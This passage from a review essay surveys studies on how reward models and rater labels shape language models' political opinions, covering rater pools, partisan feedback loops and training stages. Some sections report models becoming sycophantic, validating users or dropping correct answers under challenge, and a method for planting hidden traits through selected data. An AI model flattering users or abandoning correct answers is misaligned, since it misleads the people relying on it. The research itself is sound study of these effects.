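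The scale of a reward model's scores affects how closely it seems to match the public. Suppose three reward models rank four answers about stricter gun laws in the same order, from "strongly favour" to "strongly oppose", but score them on different scales. The table uses OpinionQA's alignment score to compare each model with a group whose answers split 40/30/20/10.

| Reward scores | Shares after softmax (%) | Alignment with the group |
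|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.1, 0, −0.1 | 29/26/24/21 | 0.87 |
| 2, 1, 0, −1 | 64/24/9/3 | 0.84 |
| 20, 10, 0, −10 | over 99.99 on the first answer | 0.67 |

### Seven reward models and the public

Elle applied the method to seven open reward models, mostly in 2024, using 493 OpinionQA questions and the PRISM data. On PRISM, alignment with the participants as a whole ranged from 0.732 for Beaver to 0.930 for a model from the OpenAssistant project. Alignment varied more between reward models than between demographic groups. Differences of scale alone could produce a range this wide, so the range isn't good evidence that the models reward different opinions.

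The ranking of the 60 OpinionQA groups by how well the models matched them was more consistent across models. The average rank correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67, where 1 means identical. Overall, the models best matched Southerners and people with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high, while people with more extreme ideologies and members of some religious groups ranked low.

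The models ranked income groups (correlation 0.91), parties (0.83) and age groups (0.80) in much the same order, but their rankings of regions (0.45) and levels of education (0.42) were far less alike. The Southern and less-educated profile is therefore an average over models that often ranked regions and levels of education differently. On PRISM, the correlations within each trait were lower, between 0.08 and 0.66.

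This profile is very different from the liberal, educated one that Santurkar and colleagues found in OpenAI's tuned models. Different rater pools could explain the contrast, but Elle does not say who labelled each model's training data. Starling's developers used labels from an AI model instead of people for Starling, one of the seven models. If raters determined which groups a reward model matches, models with different labellers should match different groups. A shared ordering therefore suggests a common cause.

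The measure itself may explain why the seven models order the groups similarly, since nearly even shares score best with the most divided groups. If several of the models had such shares, that alone would make their orders similar. The poor ranks of people with extreme ideologies fit this explanation, since such people probably agree with each other more than moderates do. Researchers could check this by scoring a perfectly even distribution against every group and seeing whether the same order appears.

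The contrast with OpenAI's models could also arise without any difference in raters, because Elle tested reward models and Santurkar and colleagues tested tuned language models. Suppose 55% of less-educated people and 85% of highly educated people favour stricter gun laws, and the raters split 60/40 in favour. A reward model that reproduces the raters' split scores 0.95 for agreement with the less-educated group and 0.75 with the highly educated one. After tuning at β = 0.1, the language model favours stricter laws 98% of the time, and its scores are 0.57 and 0.87. Tuning has shifted the closer match from the less-educated group to the highly educated one, although both models reflect the same labels.

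Elle's profile is therefore only weak evidence against the rater explanation for OpenAI's models. A better test would be whether the highest-reward answer is also each group's most common answer, since this doesn't depend on scale.

Elle also added descriptions of a person to the prompts, such as "I would describe my political views as" followed by an ideology. This had little effect on the reward models' alignment with the groups described, and the models usually matched those groups better without the description. If the scores encouraged language models to mirror a user's views, the scores should have shifted with those views, but the test is closer to role-play than to mirroring because the descriptions were worded as if they came from the person answering the survey.

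### "Freedom" and "love"

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten leading open reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored every token (a word, part of a word or a symbol) in its vocabulary as an answer. This meant about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2. The method uses neither survey questions nor softmax. Because it covers the whole vocabulary, it is certain to find the highest-scoring one-token answer.

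One developer trained two of the models on the same preference data. The Llama-based one gave its highest scores to versions of "freedom", and the Gemma-based one to versions of "love".

Christian and colleagues (2026) tested whether this was a general difference between the two families. They wrote 54 versions of the question, half asking for the worst thing instead of the best, and compared how the models ranked words from a psychological dictionary that distinguishes agency (individual goals, such as freedom and success) from communion (relationships, such as love and family). In versions about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed in versions about the worst thing.

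Both Gemma-based and Llama-based models scored communion words highly, but the Llama-based models also favoured some agency words. On average, the ten highest-scoring words included five communion words and no agency words for a Gemma-based model, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for a Llama-based model. On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models favoured words about care, loyalty and sanctity. Psychologists associate care and fairness more with liberals, and authority, loyalty and sanctity more with conservatives, so each family favoured a politically mixed set of values.

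The difference may plausibly come from the starting model, but the comparison of existing models doesn't rule out other sources. Considered alone, the starting model accounted for 27% of the variation in how closely two models' rankings agreed. However, when Christian and colleagues analysed several factors together in 2025, the models' positions on RewardBench, a leaderboard for reward models, accounted for most of the variation, and the starting model added only a little.

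#### Tracing the difference to the language models

The follow-up study found the same contrast in the Llama and Gemma language models themselves, in the probabilities they assigned to agency and communion words. The contrast appeared in both the tuned versions and the versions trained only to predict text.

Christian and colleagues then asked what reward would turn Gemma into Llama. By the formula for the optimum of preference training, a word's implied reward depends on the log-ratio of its probabilities in the two models. This ratio can be enormous for words that neither model would ever use, so they weighted it:

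score of a word = average of its two probabilities × (log of Llama's probability − log of Gemma's)

To check this measure, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words related to authority, such as "obedience" and "tradition". When they compared the copy with the original, the measure ranked all ten words at the top. In the comparison of Llama with Gemma, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" ranked last, apart from a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

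#### Training on identical labels

The strongest evidence comes from reward models that the researchers trained themselves. They started from small tuned versions of Llama and Gemma and trained both on the same preference data with the same settings, so any difference between the results can't come from the labels.

When the two models were trained on about 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap between them narrowed at first, then levelled off about a third of the way through training and never closed. As the labels drew the models closer, the Gemma-based one ranked words such as "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, while the Llama-based one ranked "families" higher and "accuracy" lower.

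The researchers repeated the training with between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from another dataset. The source of the pairs made little difference, but more pairs narrowed the gap, and about 100,000 or more seemed necessary to mitigate it. Even with that many, a gap remained between the other two reward models and one built on Alibaba's Qwen, which favoured communion more strongly than the Gemma-based one.

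Another team trained Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models on more than 630,000 pairs, and a striking difference also remained between them. The team's method was designed to preserve the starting model's ability to write text, and it may have preserved the model's values too.

The figure of 100,000 pairs comes from two small models and one contrast in values, so it shouldn't be taken as a general threshold. Many of those pairs probably had nothing to do with freedom or love. If only a few hundred pairs in a dataset contrast positions on gun control, a starting model's lean on that issue might persist through far more training.

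The researchers started from models that the companies had already tuned with preference training, so some of the values the reward models inherited may be the opinions of earlier raters. That training can't fully explain the contrast, because the versions trained only to predict text already showed it.

### A left lean without political labels

An older experiment shows that a reward model can acquire a political lean from labels that express no political opinion. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic. Three open reward models trained on ordinary preference data gave the left-leaning statements higher average scores. One of them, UltraRM, was also among Elle's seven models. We therefore shouldn't read the Southern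 and less-educated profile as conservative, since it is compatible with scoring left-leaning statements higher.

Raters could have caused the lean in those three models, so Fulay and colleagues also trained reward models to distinguish true statements from false ones. They took four datasets, covering subjects such as school science and facts from Wikipedia, and removed the small amount of explicitly political material. They then trained Pythia base models of three sizes on each dataset. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the reward model still scored left-leaning statements higher on average.

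The labels recorded whether a statement was true, so a preference for answers that match political beliefs can't explain this result. Phrases shared by false and right-leaning statements could have produced it, but a simple model based on short word sequences showed a similar pattern on only one of the four datasets. The left lean was especially strong on climate, energy and labour unions, while on taxation right-leaning statements scored higher.

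The researchers did not establish where the lean came from, but pretraining text is one possible source. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used language models to classify samples of several training datasets by political leaning. They found about 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in the Pile, which Pythia was trained on. A base model might learn from such text to associate left-leaning positions with factual writing, and training on truth could then strengthen the association. Alternatively, the left-leaning statements GPT-3.5 wrote may have sounded more factual than its right-leaning ones.

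Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in all six datasets they examined. For every right-leaning document, there were between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning ones in pretraining data, 6.3 in a set of demonstrations and 4.5 in a preference dataset. The demonstrations and preference data belong to OLMo 3, an open model. Its base version already took the same side as its tuned versions on the policy issues tested.

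This pattern is consistent with inheritance, but it can't show which data produced the opinions. All the datasets leaned the same way on each issue, so a model's positions would correlate with any of them. Preference data can also contain a high share of left-leaning text without the chosen and rejected answers differing in values.

### Weighing inheritance against imprinting

The experiments with identical labels show that part of a reward model's values comes from its starting model. They do not show how much comes from raters, because the labels could account for what the models have in common. The Llama-based and Gemma-based models became more alike during training, so the labels had some influence.

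Across 24 reward models and similarly tuned language models, Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that those with higher RewardBench scores were more likely to favour sentences that contradicted racial and religious stereotypes. But this relationship disappeared among models built from the same family of starting models. They conclude that the family predicts the avoidance of stereotypes better than the RewardBench score does. The models weren't trained on identical labels, so preference data may explain part of the difference between families.

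Two models in that study scored differently even though both were built on Llama 3.1 and the labels for the larger one, INF-ORM-70B, derived from those for the smaller one, Skywork-8B. When two sentences differed only in whether a pronoun was male or female, Skywork-8B scored the female version higher in 27% of pairs and INF-ORM-70B in 47%. Size and training method may explain the difference. The format of the test may also explain it, since adding an instruction to complete the sentence raised Skywork-8B's figure to 39%.

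Reward models can also distort the preferences in the labels they learn from. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that four models trained on the Skywork data often relied on stylistic features more heavily than human labelers did. If the same happens with opinions, a reward model could favor an opinion more strongly than its raters do, and the extra preference would not come from them.

A reward model may sometimes learn the reverse of what raters believe. In the 2025 token search, some models gave very low scores to words for gay and Black people. Christian and colleagues suspect that these words appear disproportionately in answers that raters rejected as unsafe. A rater who rejects an answer because it is hateful toward a group could help lower the score of that group's name.

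Whether a reward model's political lean comes more from its starting model or from the preference labels probably depends on how many labelled pairs contrast opposing views. Such pairs are scarce in the standard datasets that Bhatia and colleagues examined, so the starting model's lean has a good chance of surviving. A developer could measure the labels' contribution by training two reward models from the same starting model, one with the pairs that contrast positions on gun control and one without them, and comparing their scores on new answers about guns.

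## Experiments that train models on different groups' labels

Researchers have begun to train copies of one model on labels from different groups, keep everything else the same, and compare the copies' answers. But none of the experiments described here combines labels from real people, answers that take opposing political positions, and a measure of the trained model's political opinions.

### Labels from real people

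For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a model's answers to prompts about gender. The researchers used an uncensored open model and told it to write some of the answers as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person, so answers to the same prompt could differ sharply in their values. Each participant rated five answers on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness (how well an answer recognises the user's feelings), which gave 27,375 ratings.

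The groups judged the same material differently. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's, while liberals and conservatives did not differ significantly on toxicity. For emotional awareness, conservatives' odds of giving a higher rating were 27% above liberals', and Black participants' odds were 44% above White participants'. Differences in odds sound larger than the corresponding differences in shares. For example, if half of women agreed that an answer was toxic, about 45% of men would.

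The researchers then used DPO to train separate copies of seven open models, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from each group. GPT-4o-mini scored the results. It rated answers as emotionally aware about 5 percentage points more often when they came from copies trained on liberals' ratings than from copies trained on conservatives' ratings. Copies trained on White participants' ratings had a similar advantage over those trained on Black participants' ratings. Copies trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 points lower for toxicity, on a 0-to-100 scale, than copies trained on men's.

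Conservatives gave higher ratings for emotional awareness than liberals did, but their models scored lower on it. This is possible because DPO trains a model on which answers a group rated above others, so rating generously has no effect if it raises every score equally. The difference between the models must come from which answers each group preferred, or from how consistently it preferred them. It may also depend on the grader, GPT-4o-mini. If its scores follow liberals' standard for emotional awareness more closely than conservatives', a model that had learned the conservative standard perfectly would still score lower. Two human experts agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 85% of a sample of 50 answers, but this doesn't show which group's standard its scores follow.

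Differences between rater groups did not carry over from one quality to the other. Copies trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings showed no significant difference in emotional awareness, and copies trained on liberals' and conservatives' ratings of emotional awareness showed none in toxicity. These null results are informative because the two qualities were connected in training. Toxicity ratings from all participants together raised the models' emotional awareness by 7 points, nearly as much as the ratings of emotional awareness did.

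These experiments show that changing who labels the same prompts and answers can change a model's behaviour. They measured toxicity and emotional awareness, which are qualities of an answer rather than positions on an issue, so they do not show that the model's political opinions change. The participants also applied the researchers' definitions instead of choosing the answer they preferred, so the results provide little evidence about whether raters prefer answers that match their beliefs.

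#### Majority votes and disagreement

Ali and colleagues also compared ways of handling disagreement. About three people rated each answer, and they gave different ratings in 85% of cases. The table shows how much training reduced toxicity with each method of combining the ratings.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
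| Majority rating for each answer | −0.158 |
| One randomly chosen rating for each answer | −0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

*Difference from the models before this training, averaged over seven models, on a scale from 0 to 1.*

Training on every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority rating. It also gave the models more training examples, which could explain part of the advantage. But training on the average rating worked almost as well, even though the average, like the majority, gives only one label per answer. The disagreement itself therefore seems to contain useful information.

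The majority vote did barely better than a rating picked at random. With about three raters and a five-point scale, the raters often all choose different points, and the researchers broke such ties randomly. A vote between two answers by a larger panel would behave differently. The comparison also measured overall toxicity, not whose standard prevailed, so it doesn't test the earlier prediction that majority voting removes a minority's opinion from the model.

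All the comparisons between groups used DPO, and the size of the differences may depend on the training method. The researchers also used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that scores several sampled answers against each other, to train other copies on everyone's ratings of both qualities. Toxicity fell by 0.020 with GRPO, versus 0.159 with DPO. If models learn this much less from the same ratings under GRPO, they may also pick up less of the difference between two rater pools.

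### Labels from simulated partisans

*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots' political opinions could drift apart if Democrats and Republicans prefer different chatbots and each company trains on its own users' feedback. The researchers trained one copy of a model on labels from a simulated audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and another on labels from one with those proportions reversed.

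The experiment used the 500 OpinionQA training questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. The model wrote eight answers to each question, each picking one of the poll's options. Fifty simulated users then labeled the answers. Simulated Democrats chose an answer with the option most popular among Democrats in the poll and rejected one with the least popular option. Simulated Republicans did the same using Republican support. One copy of the model was trained on the Democratic labels and another on the Republican labels, both using DPO with β = 0.1 and the same questions and candidate answers.

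The researchers tested the copies on 160 other questions with large partisan gaps, without saying anything about who was asking.

| Model | Questions on which the two copies chose different answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% |

*Averages of five training runs for each model.*

In all 15 runs, the copy with the mostly Democratic audience chose answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats relative to Republicans than the other copy's answers. This consistency is good evidence that labels can move a model's default opinions, because random variation in training would have produced the opposite result about half the time. The percentages in the table are a less reliable measure of political influence, because the researchers did not train two copies on the same audience to see how often their answers would differ by chance.

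#### Why simulated labels assume belief-matching

This experiment tests only the last of the hypothesis's four links, whether a model trained on labels that lean one way gives answers that lean the same way. The design guarantees the other three. Simulated users always reward their party's opinion, the researchers set the audience's lean at 90/10, and the two answers in each pair differ in how much support they have within the user's party. The simulation also removes disagreement within parties. If 55% of Democrats in the poll picked an option, every simulated Democrat would favour it.

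Real raters' labels probably reflect their opinions much more weakly. Suppose raters choose the answer they agree with 56% of the time, the upper limit for any one feature of an answer in Sharma and colleagues' regression. An audience of 90% Democrats would then produce labels that split about 55/45 on a question that divides the parties, instead of 90/10. Törnberg and colleagues say their design is meant to show the mechanism, not to estimate its size in commercial models.

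#### How far the labels moved the models

Even these one-sided labels moved the models less than the formula for the optimum predicts. With labels split 90/10 and β = 0.1, each copy should give its audience's preferred answer nearly every time, so the two copies should disagree on almost every question where the parties' favourites differ. They disagreed on between an eighth and two-fifths of the test questions, although the test may have included questions on which the parties shared a favourite.

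The likely reason is that training stopped well before the optimum. When the researchers made one pass through the data instead of two and cut the learning rate to a third, the copies of Qwen and Mistral disagreed on only 3–4% of questions. Adding labels increased disagreement in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, from 20.6% to 32.9% as the researchers raised the number of simulated users per question from 10 to 50 and kept the audience's politics the same.

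Törnberg and colleagues used the same small model to test a remedy, which was to replace some of each audience's labels with labels from the whole OpinionQA population. The middle column shows roughly how partisan the resulting mix of labels would be if that population were evenly split between the parties.

| Labels from the whole population | Approximate partisan split | Copies chose different answers |
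|---|---|---|
| None | 90/10 | 31.9% |
| 25% | 80/20 | 21.3% |
| 50% | 70/30 | 16.9% |
| 75% | 60/40 | 10.0% |
| All | 50/50 | 3.8% |

*One training run for each row.*

The bottom row partly makes up for the missing control. Its two copies learned from the same population but still disagreed on 3.8% of questions, and chance variation of that size would explain only a small part of the 31.9% disagreement in the top row.

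At the optimum with β = 0.1, amplification makes labels split 60/40 and labels split 90/10 produce nearly the same model. In the rows in between, however, disagreement between the copies fell steadily as the labels became more balanced. When training is short, the size of the majority in a rater pool may therefore matter a good deal, and a developer could reduce a model's lean without eliminating the lean in the pool. The evidence for this is weak because it comes from a single run of a very small model.

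#### Subjects missing from the labels

Preference datasets can't cover every political issue, so it matters whether labels on one subject affect answers on another. Törnberg and colleagues removed all training questions on one of four broad subjects, trained new pairs of copies on the rest and tested them on the missing subject. The Qwen2.5-1.5B copies still gave different answers to 34–40% of questions, depending on the prompt format, and kept at least about two-thirds of their partisan difference.

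The other models were less consistent. Mistral's copies showed a stable partisan difference mainly on economic policy and welfare. For GPT-OSS, the largest of the three, the direction of the difference varied with the subject and the prompt format. The test for foreign policy used only eight questions. Labels on a few issues can shift a model's answers on others, but the evidence doesn't show that training a model on liberal answers about taxes, for example, will reliably make it liberal about immigration.

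#### Mirroring from a balanced audience

The same team tested whether labels could teach a model to mirror each user's views instead of shifting its default answers. They trained one copy of each model on a balanced mix of Democrats' and Republicans' labels and stated the user's party in every training prompt. The model could therefore learn a different answer for each party, even though the labels favored neither party overall.

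After this training, Mistral gave Democrats and Republicans different answers on 19–24% of unseen questions, while Qwen2.5-1.5B did so on only 3–4%. The results for GPT-OSS depended on the prompt format. Mistral had responded least to a one-sided audience and Qwen most, so the models that pick up opinions most easily in training may not be the ones that most readily mirror their audience. But the researchers ran this test only once per model, and with only three models, the pattern could be a coincidence.

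#### A feedback loop between users and models

A chatbot that moves towards its users' politics could attract more users like them, whose feedback would then move it further. In an earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans, several of the same researchers found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The difference was 10 percentage points in the first task and 20 in a later one that paid participants for accuracy. If two chatbots competed for equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, a 20-point difference would give each an audience split 60/40, much less lopsided than the 90/10 split in the training experiment.

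Törnberg and colleagues combined the two sets of results in a simulation with 5,000 users and four chatbots. In the simulation, users tend to pick the chatbot closest to their own politics, and each chatbot moves towards the average opinion of its users. Another term in the model pulls each chatbot back to the centre. Small initial differences between chatbots grew when users cared enough about politics and the chatbots learned quickly enough from feedback. The experimental figures were compatible with either growth or no growth. Giving every chatbot the same pooled feedback suppressed the growth, as did randomly reassigning feedback between chatbots.

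The loop can start only if a company trains on its own users' preferences. It would not start at a company that relied only on hired raters, because a change in its users' politics would not change the rater pool.

### Whether a group's opinions make a model more agreeable

Training on a group's opinions rewards a model for saying what that group likes to hear, so it might make the model more sycophantic. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, tested this with 13 groups of Americans, each defined by party, gender, education, income or marital status. They had a language model turn OpinionQA questions into ordinary chat messages and write replies that each argued for one of the poll's options. In every preference pair, the chosen reply argued for the group's most common answer and the rejected reply for a different one. These labels are more one-sided than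 labels from a 90/10 audience, because replies arguing for a minority opinion within the group are never chosen.

The researchers trained four open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, separately for each group. On unseen questions, DPO raised the models' match with Democrats' most common answers from 40% to 53%, and with Republicans' from 35% to 42%. Both parties had the same number of training pairs. The models started closer to Democrats, and labels may have less effect when they go against an existing lean, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

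The change was specific to the group. When two groups had different favourites, a model trained on one group's labels picked that group's favourite 41% of the time and the other group's 28% of the time, compared with 29% for each before training. A model that had only learned to prefer popular answers would have picked both favourites more often.

#### What happened to sycophancy

Zhao and colleagues then tested the models on prompts that did not state the user's group. Some were Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster in the wrong. Another model rated how strongly each reply validated the poster, how much it accepted their account and how much it hedged. Other tests measured whether a model abandoned a correct factual answer after a user suggested a wrong one or asked, "Are you sure?"

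The models did not become more agreeable in general. Training on Democrats' answers increased validation in three of the four models, while training on Republicans' answers reduced it in all four. The gap between the two versions was about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Yet when challenged, the Democrat-trained models switched from a correct to an incorrect answer less often, on about 10% of questions compared with 13% for the Republican-trained models.

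Some of the extra validation may reflect opinion rather than flattery. In one post, a man had left work for five hours when his grandmother was in hospital, and his supervisor later accused him of taking advantage. The Democrat-trained version of one model reassured him and faulted the employer, while the Republican-trained version stressed workplace policies. The most similar item in the training data was a poll question about whether people had reduced their working hours to balance work and family. The most common answer was yes among Democrats and no among Republicans.

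Zhao and colleagues caution that this similarity doesn't prove that the poll question shaped the reply. If it did, labels about survey topics can change the personal advice a model gives, and an audit limited to political questions would miss the change. That influence would be a form of imprinting, since nothing in the post revealed the man's politics. The researchers trained each version only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

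### Whether neutral material can carry opinions

Most preference labels have nothing to do with politics. They could still influence a model's opinions if the raters' tastes in style or tone were linked to their politics and the model learned the connection. An Anthropic experiment made this more plausible by showing that one model could pick up another's preference for owls from number sequences the other had generated. Raters, however, only choose between texts that someone else wrote.

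#### Neutral conversations from four countries

Priyank Shethia and a colleague at Stanford tested the idea with real raters, and the colleague described the work in the LessWrong post *Do LLMs learn hidden preferences from neutral feedback*. They used the PRISM dataset, in which participants had scored models' answers, and kept only conversations in which participants had not been steered towards values or controversy. From these they took about 600 preference pairs each for the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. They used DPO to train a copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B on each country's pairs and compared its answers to international poll questions with the public's.

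The copies did not reliably move towards the opinions of their own raters' countries. For example, the copy trained on British labels matched Chilean opinion very slightly better than the copy trained on Chilean labels did. All four copies resembled American and British opinion more than Chilean or Mexican opinion, probably because the starting model already did.

The labels did slightly affect the copies' style. For instance, the American-trained copy used more colons, and the British-trained copy used more question marks. A classifier using 22 style features could tell the two apart only 53% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

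This result fits the view that a label can convey a rater's opinion only when the two answers differ in opinion. It's weak evidence that neutral labels never matter, because the model was very small and each copy was trained on only a few hundred pairs. The post warns that confounders and random noise could have affected the patterns. Grouping raters by country is also an imprecise way to vary their political beliefs.

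*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026) presents a method for selecting parts of an ordinary preference dataset so that a model trained on them acquires traits that the individual examples don't reveal. The method selects examples deliberately, and it is a separate question whether a rater pool's everyday preferences could create a similar pattern by accident.

#### Sports teams and political opinions

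Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, looked for indirect transfer without using raters or preference labels. Terry used supervised fine-tuning to train two copies of Qwen2.5-32B on about 100 examples each, all asking for the model's favourite sports team. One copy learned to name teams from the American South, and the other learned to name teams from coastal states. Terry expected the Southern copy to become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal.

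The copies then rated their support for nine political positions, parties and institutions from 0 to 9. Both differed from the original model on many questions, but usually in similar ways and without a clear lean to either side. Both rated the Second Amendment higher than the original did, and both also rated abortion favorably. Both occasionally rated gay marriage 1, while the original nearly always rated it 9.

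Terry suggests that the training may simply have taught the copies to state opinions, since the original model usually denied having any. The training may also have made them less coherent. When Terry asked for explanations, some were contradictory or made no sense.

The experiment shows that comparing a tuned model only with the original can mislead. If Terry had trained only the Southern copy, its increased support for gun rights could have looked like the expected effect of Southern loyalties. But the coastal copy changed in the same direction, which suggests that tuning itself, rather than the content of the examples, caused the change. Studies of rater pools likewise need a second copy trained on an opposing group's labels.

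### What human-label experiments have yet to test

The experiments that used preference data each supply part of the evidence needed to test imprinting.

| Experiment | Source of the labels | Contrasting opinions in the answers | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | 1,095 people | Some, on gender | Toxicity and emotional awareness |
| Törnberg and colleagues | Simulated partisans | Yes | Political opinions |
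| Zhao and colleagues | Poll results | Yes | Political opinions and sycophancy |
| Four-country test | People in four countries | Few, if any | National opinions |

In the missing experiment, researchers would recruit liberals and conservatives, record their views on specific issues and have both groups label the same pairs of answers, such as one for stricter gun laws and one against. The recruits would judge which answer was better overall, as raters do in commercial work. The researchers would then train separate copies of the same model on each group's labels and test the models' default opinions on new questions.

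Collecting enough labels to detect a difference between groups need not be expensive. Suppose liberals support stricter gun laws, conservatives oppose them, and each rater picks their own side's answer 56% of the time. With independent labels, about 270 from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If two copies of an evenly divided model were trained to the optimum at β = 0.1, the copy trained on liberals' labels would favour stricter laws 92% of the time and the copy trained on conservatives' labels 8% of the time. The simulated-partisan experiment suggests that ordinary training would leave the copies much closer together, but measuring how close would require real labels.

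Several additions would make the result easier to interpret. Training pairs of model copies on different labels from the same group would show how much the answers vary by chance. Varying the politics that askers state would separate imprinting, where a model adopts its raters' opinions, from mirroring, where it matches the asker's. Rater pools with a modest majority would be more realistic than pools drawn entirely from one side.

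Researchers would also need to mix the political labels with many more labels about code, summaries and everyday questions. Every experiment here that used opinionated answers trained its models on those answers alone, so none shows whether a lean in a few hundred political labels would still affect a model trained on a full commercial dataset.

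## Experiments on which training stage sets a model's opinions

A model learns from example answers before a developer trains it on preference labels. If those examples have already set its opinions, raters who only choose between its answers may change them little. Two sets of experiments measured the effect of each stage, and their results seem to conflict. In one, preference training with standard datasets moved most of the model's stances only slightly from where they were after it learned from the examples. In the other, preference training greatly amplified small imbalances in the labels.

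### Stances learned from example answers

Bhatia and colleagues trained four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama-3 family and two from Qwen-3. They saved copies throughout training and asked each copy 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. The questions came from the PRISM participants' messages. The models gave five free-form answers to each question, and GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them.

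Their main measure, drift, is the change in the share of answers that take a given stance. A drift of 0.10 in support means support rose by 10 percentage points.

SFT changed stances early, and the change depended on the examples. When the researchers trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, its share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 0.38. That share came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of tasks and answers generated by text-davinci-003, raised neutrality by only 0.01 and support by 0.15.

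These shifts match the stances in the data. About 72% of the relevant WildChat conversations were neutral, while 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive. In a sample of WildChat's neutral answers, 62% were refusals and 38% discussed both sides.

Neither dataset was meant to teach opinions. But OpenAI's tuned models wrote the answers in both, so the opinions of OpenAI's raters could have reached the new models through these demonstrations, though the experiment doesn't trace the opinions back to the raters.

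A team at Google DeepMind found that SFT also has the largest effect in commercial models, though on safety rather than opinions. The team applied Gemini's SFT data to pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The resulting models behaved much like the released ones on tests such as whether they refuse harmful requests or cheat on programming tasks. The team does not claim that this holds for other companies' models.

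SFT may have less effect on which side a model takes. Ceron and colleagues found that models' stances on eight policy issues had a correlation of 0.88 with the stances in their training data, and most base models already showed the pattern. A possible explanation for both studies' results is that pretraining largely determines which side a model favours, while SFT determines how often it takes a side.

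### What standard preference labels added

Bhatia and colleagues then trained their SFT models on two preference datasets, using about 61,000 pairs from each. They compared DPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, and SimPO, which resembles DPO but needs no reference model. SimPO's training signal fades once the chosen answer scores higher than the rejected one by a set margin.

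They conclude that preference training with these datasets causes "minimal to no value drift", but the drift in their figures is small on some topics and moderate on others. Support for abortion rose by 0.05 with PPO and 0.07 with DPO. Support for climate action rose by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO, more than the 0.15 rise in support for immigration that SFT on Alpaca had produced.

Even the larger shifts are weak evidence about human raters, because they come from UltraFeedback, a dataset whose ratings an AI model supplied. Anthropic's crowdworkers labelled the other dataset, HH-RLHF. Bhatia and colleagues chart its effect on stances on abortion, which stayed roughly level, and report the same stability on other topics.

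The UltraFeedback shifts don't look like the effect of a consistent opinion in the labels either. On immigration, SimPO raised support by 0.18, while DPO raised opposition by 0.10 using the same labels. The methods shared a fall in neutrality on all three topics for which the researchers give figures. The labels may have favoured responses that engaged with a question over refusals. A useful answer to "What can we do to fight climate change?" counts as support for climate action, whatever the labeller thinks about climate policy.

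To see whether the labels could have carried opinions, the researchers measured the gap in stance between chosen and rejected answers. The gap is 0 when both answers take the same stance and about 1.4 when one clearly supports a position and the other clearly opposes it. In both datasets, the gap was very small for most pairs. The answers differed mainly in length, tone and style.

### Labels on answers that take opposite sides

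The researchers next built a dataset with a wide gap between the chosen and rejected answers. They took 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics and had a larger Qwen model write two answers to each, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They marked the supportive answer as chosen throughout one version of the dataset and the opposing answer throughout the other. No rater pool would be this unanimous, so the experiment tests the effect of labels at their strongest.

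| Method | Abortion, UltraFeedback | Abortion, wide gap | Immigration, UltraFeedback | Immigration, wide gap | Climate action, UltraFeedback | Climate action, wide gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.07 | +0.84 | +0.02 | +0.53 | +0.01 | +0.44 |
| SimPO | +0.11 | +0.43 | +0.18 | +0.15 | +0.27 | +0.24 |
| PPO | +0.05 | −0.01 | +0.11 | 0.00 | +0.20 | +0.05 |

*Change in support during preference training, as reported by Bhatia and colleagues. The wide-gap figures are for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model after SFT on WildChat, with the supportive answer always chosen.*

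With DPO, the wide gap had a large effect. Reversing the labels reversed that effect, raising opposition by 0.90 on abortion, 0.46 on immigration and 0.57 on climate action. Preference labels can therefore override the stances a model learned in SFT.

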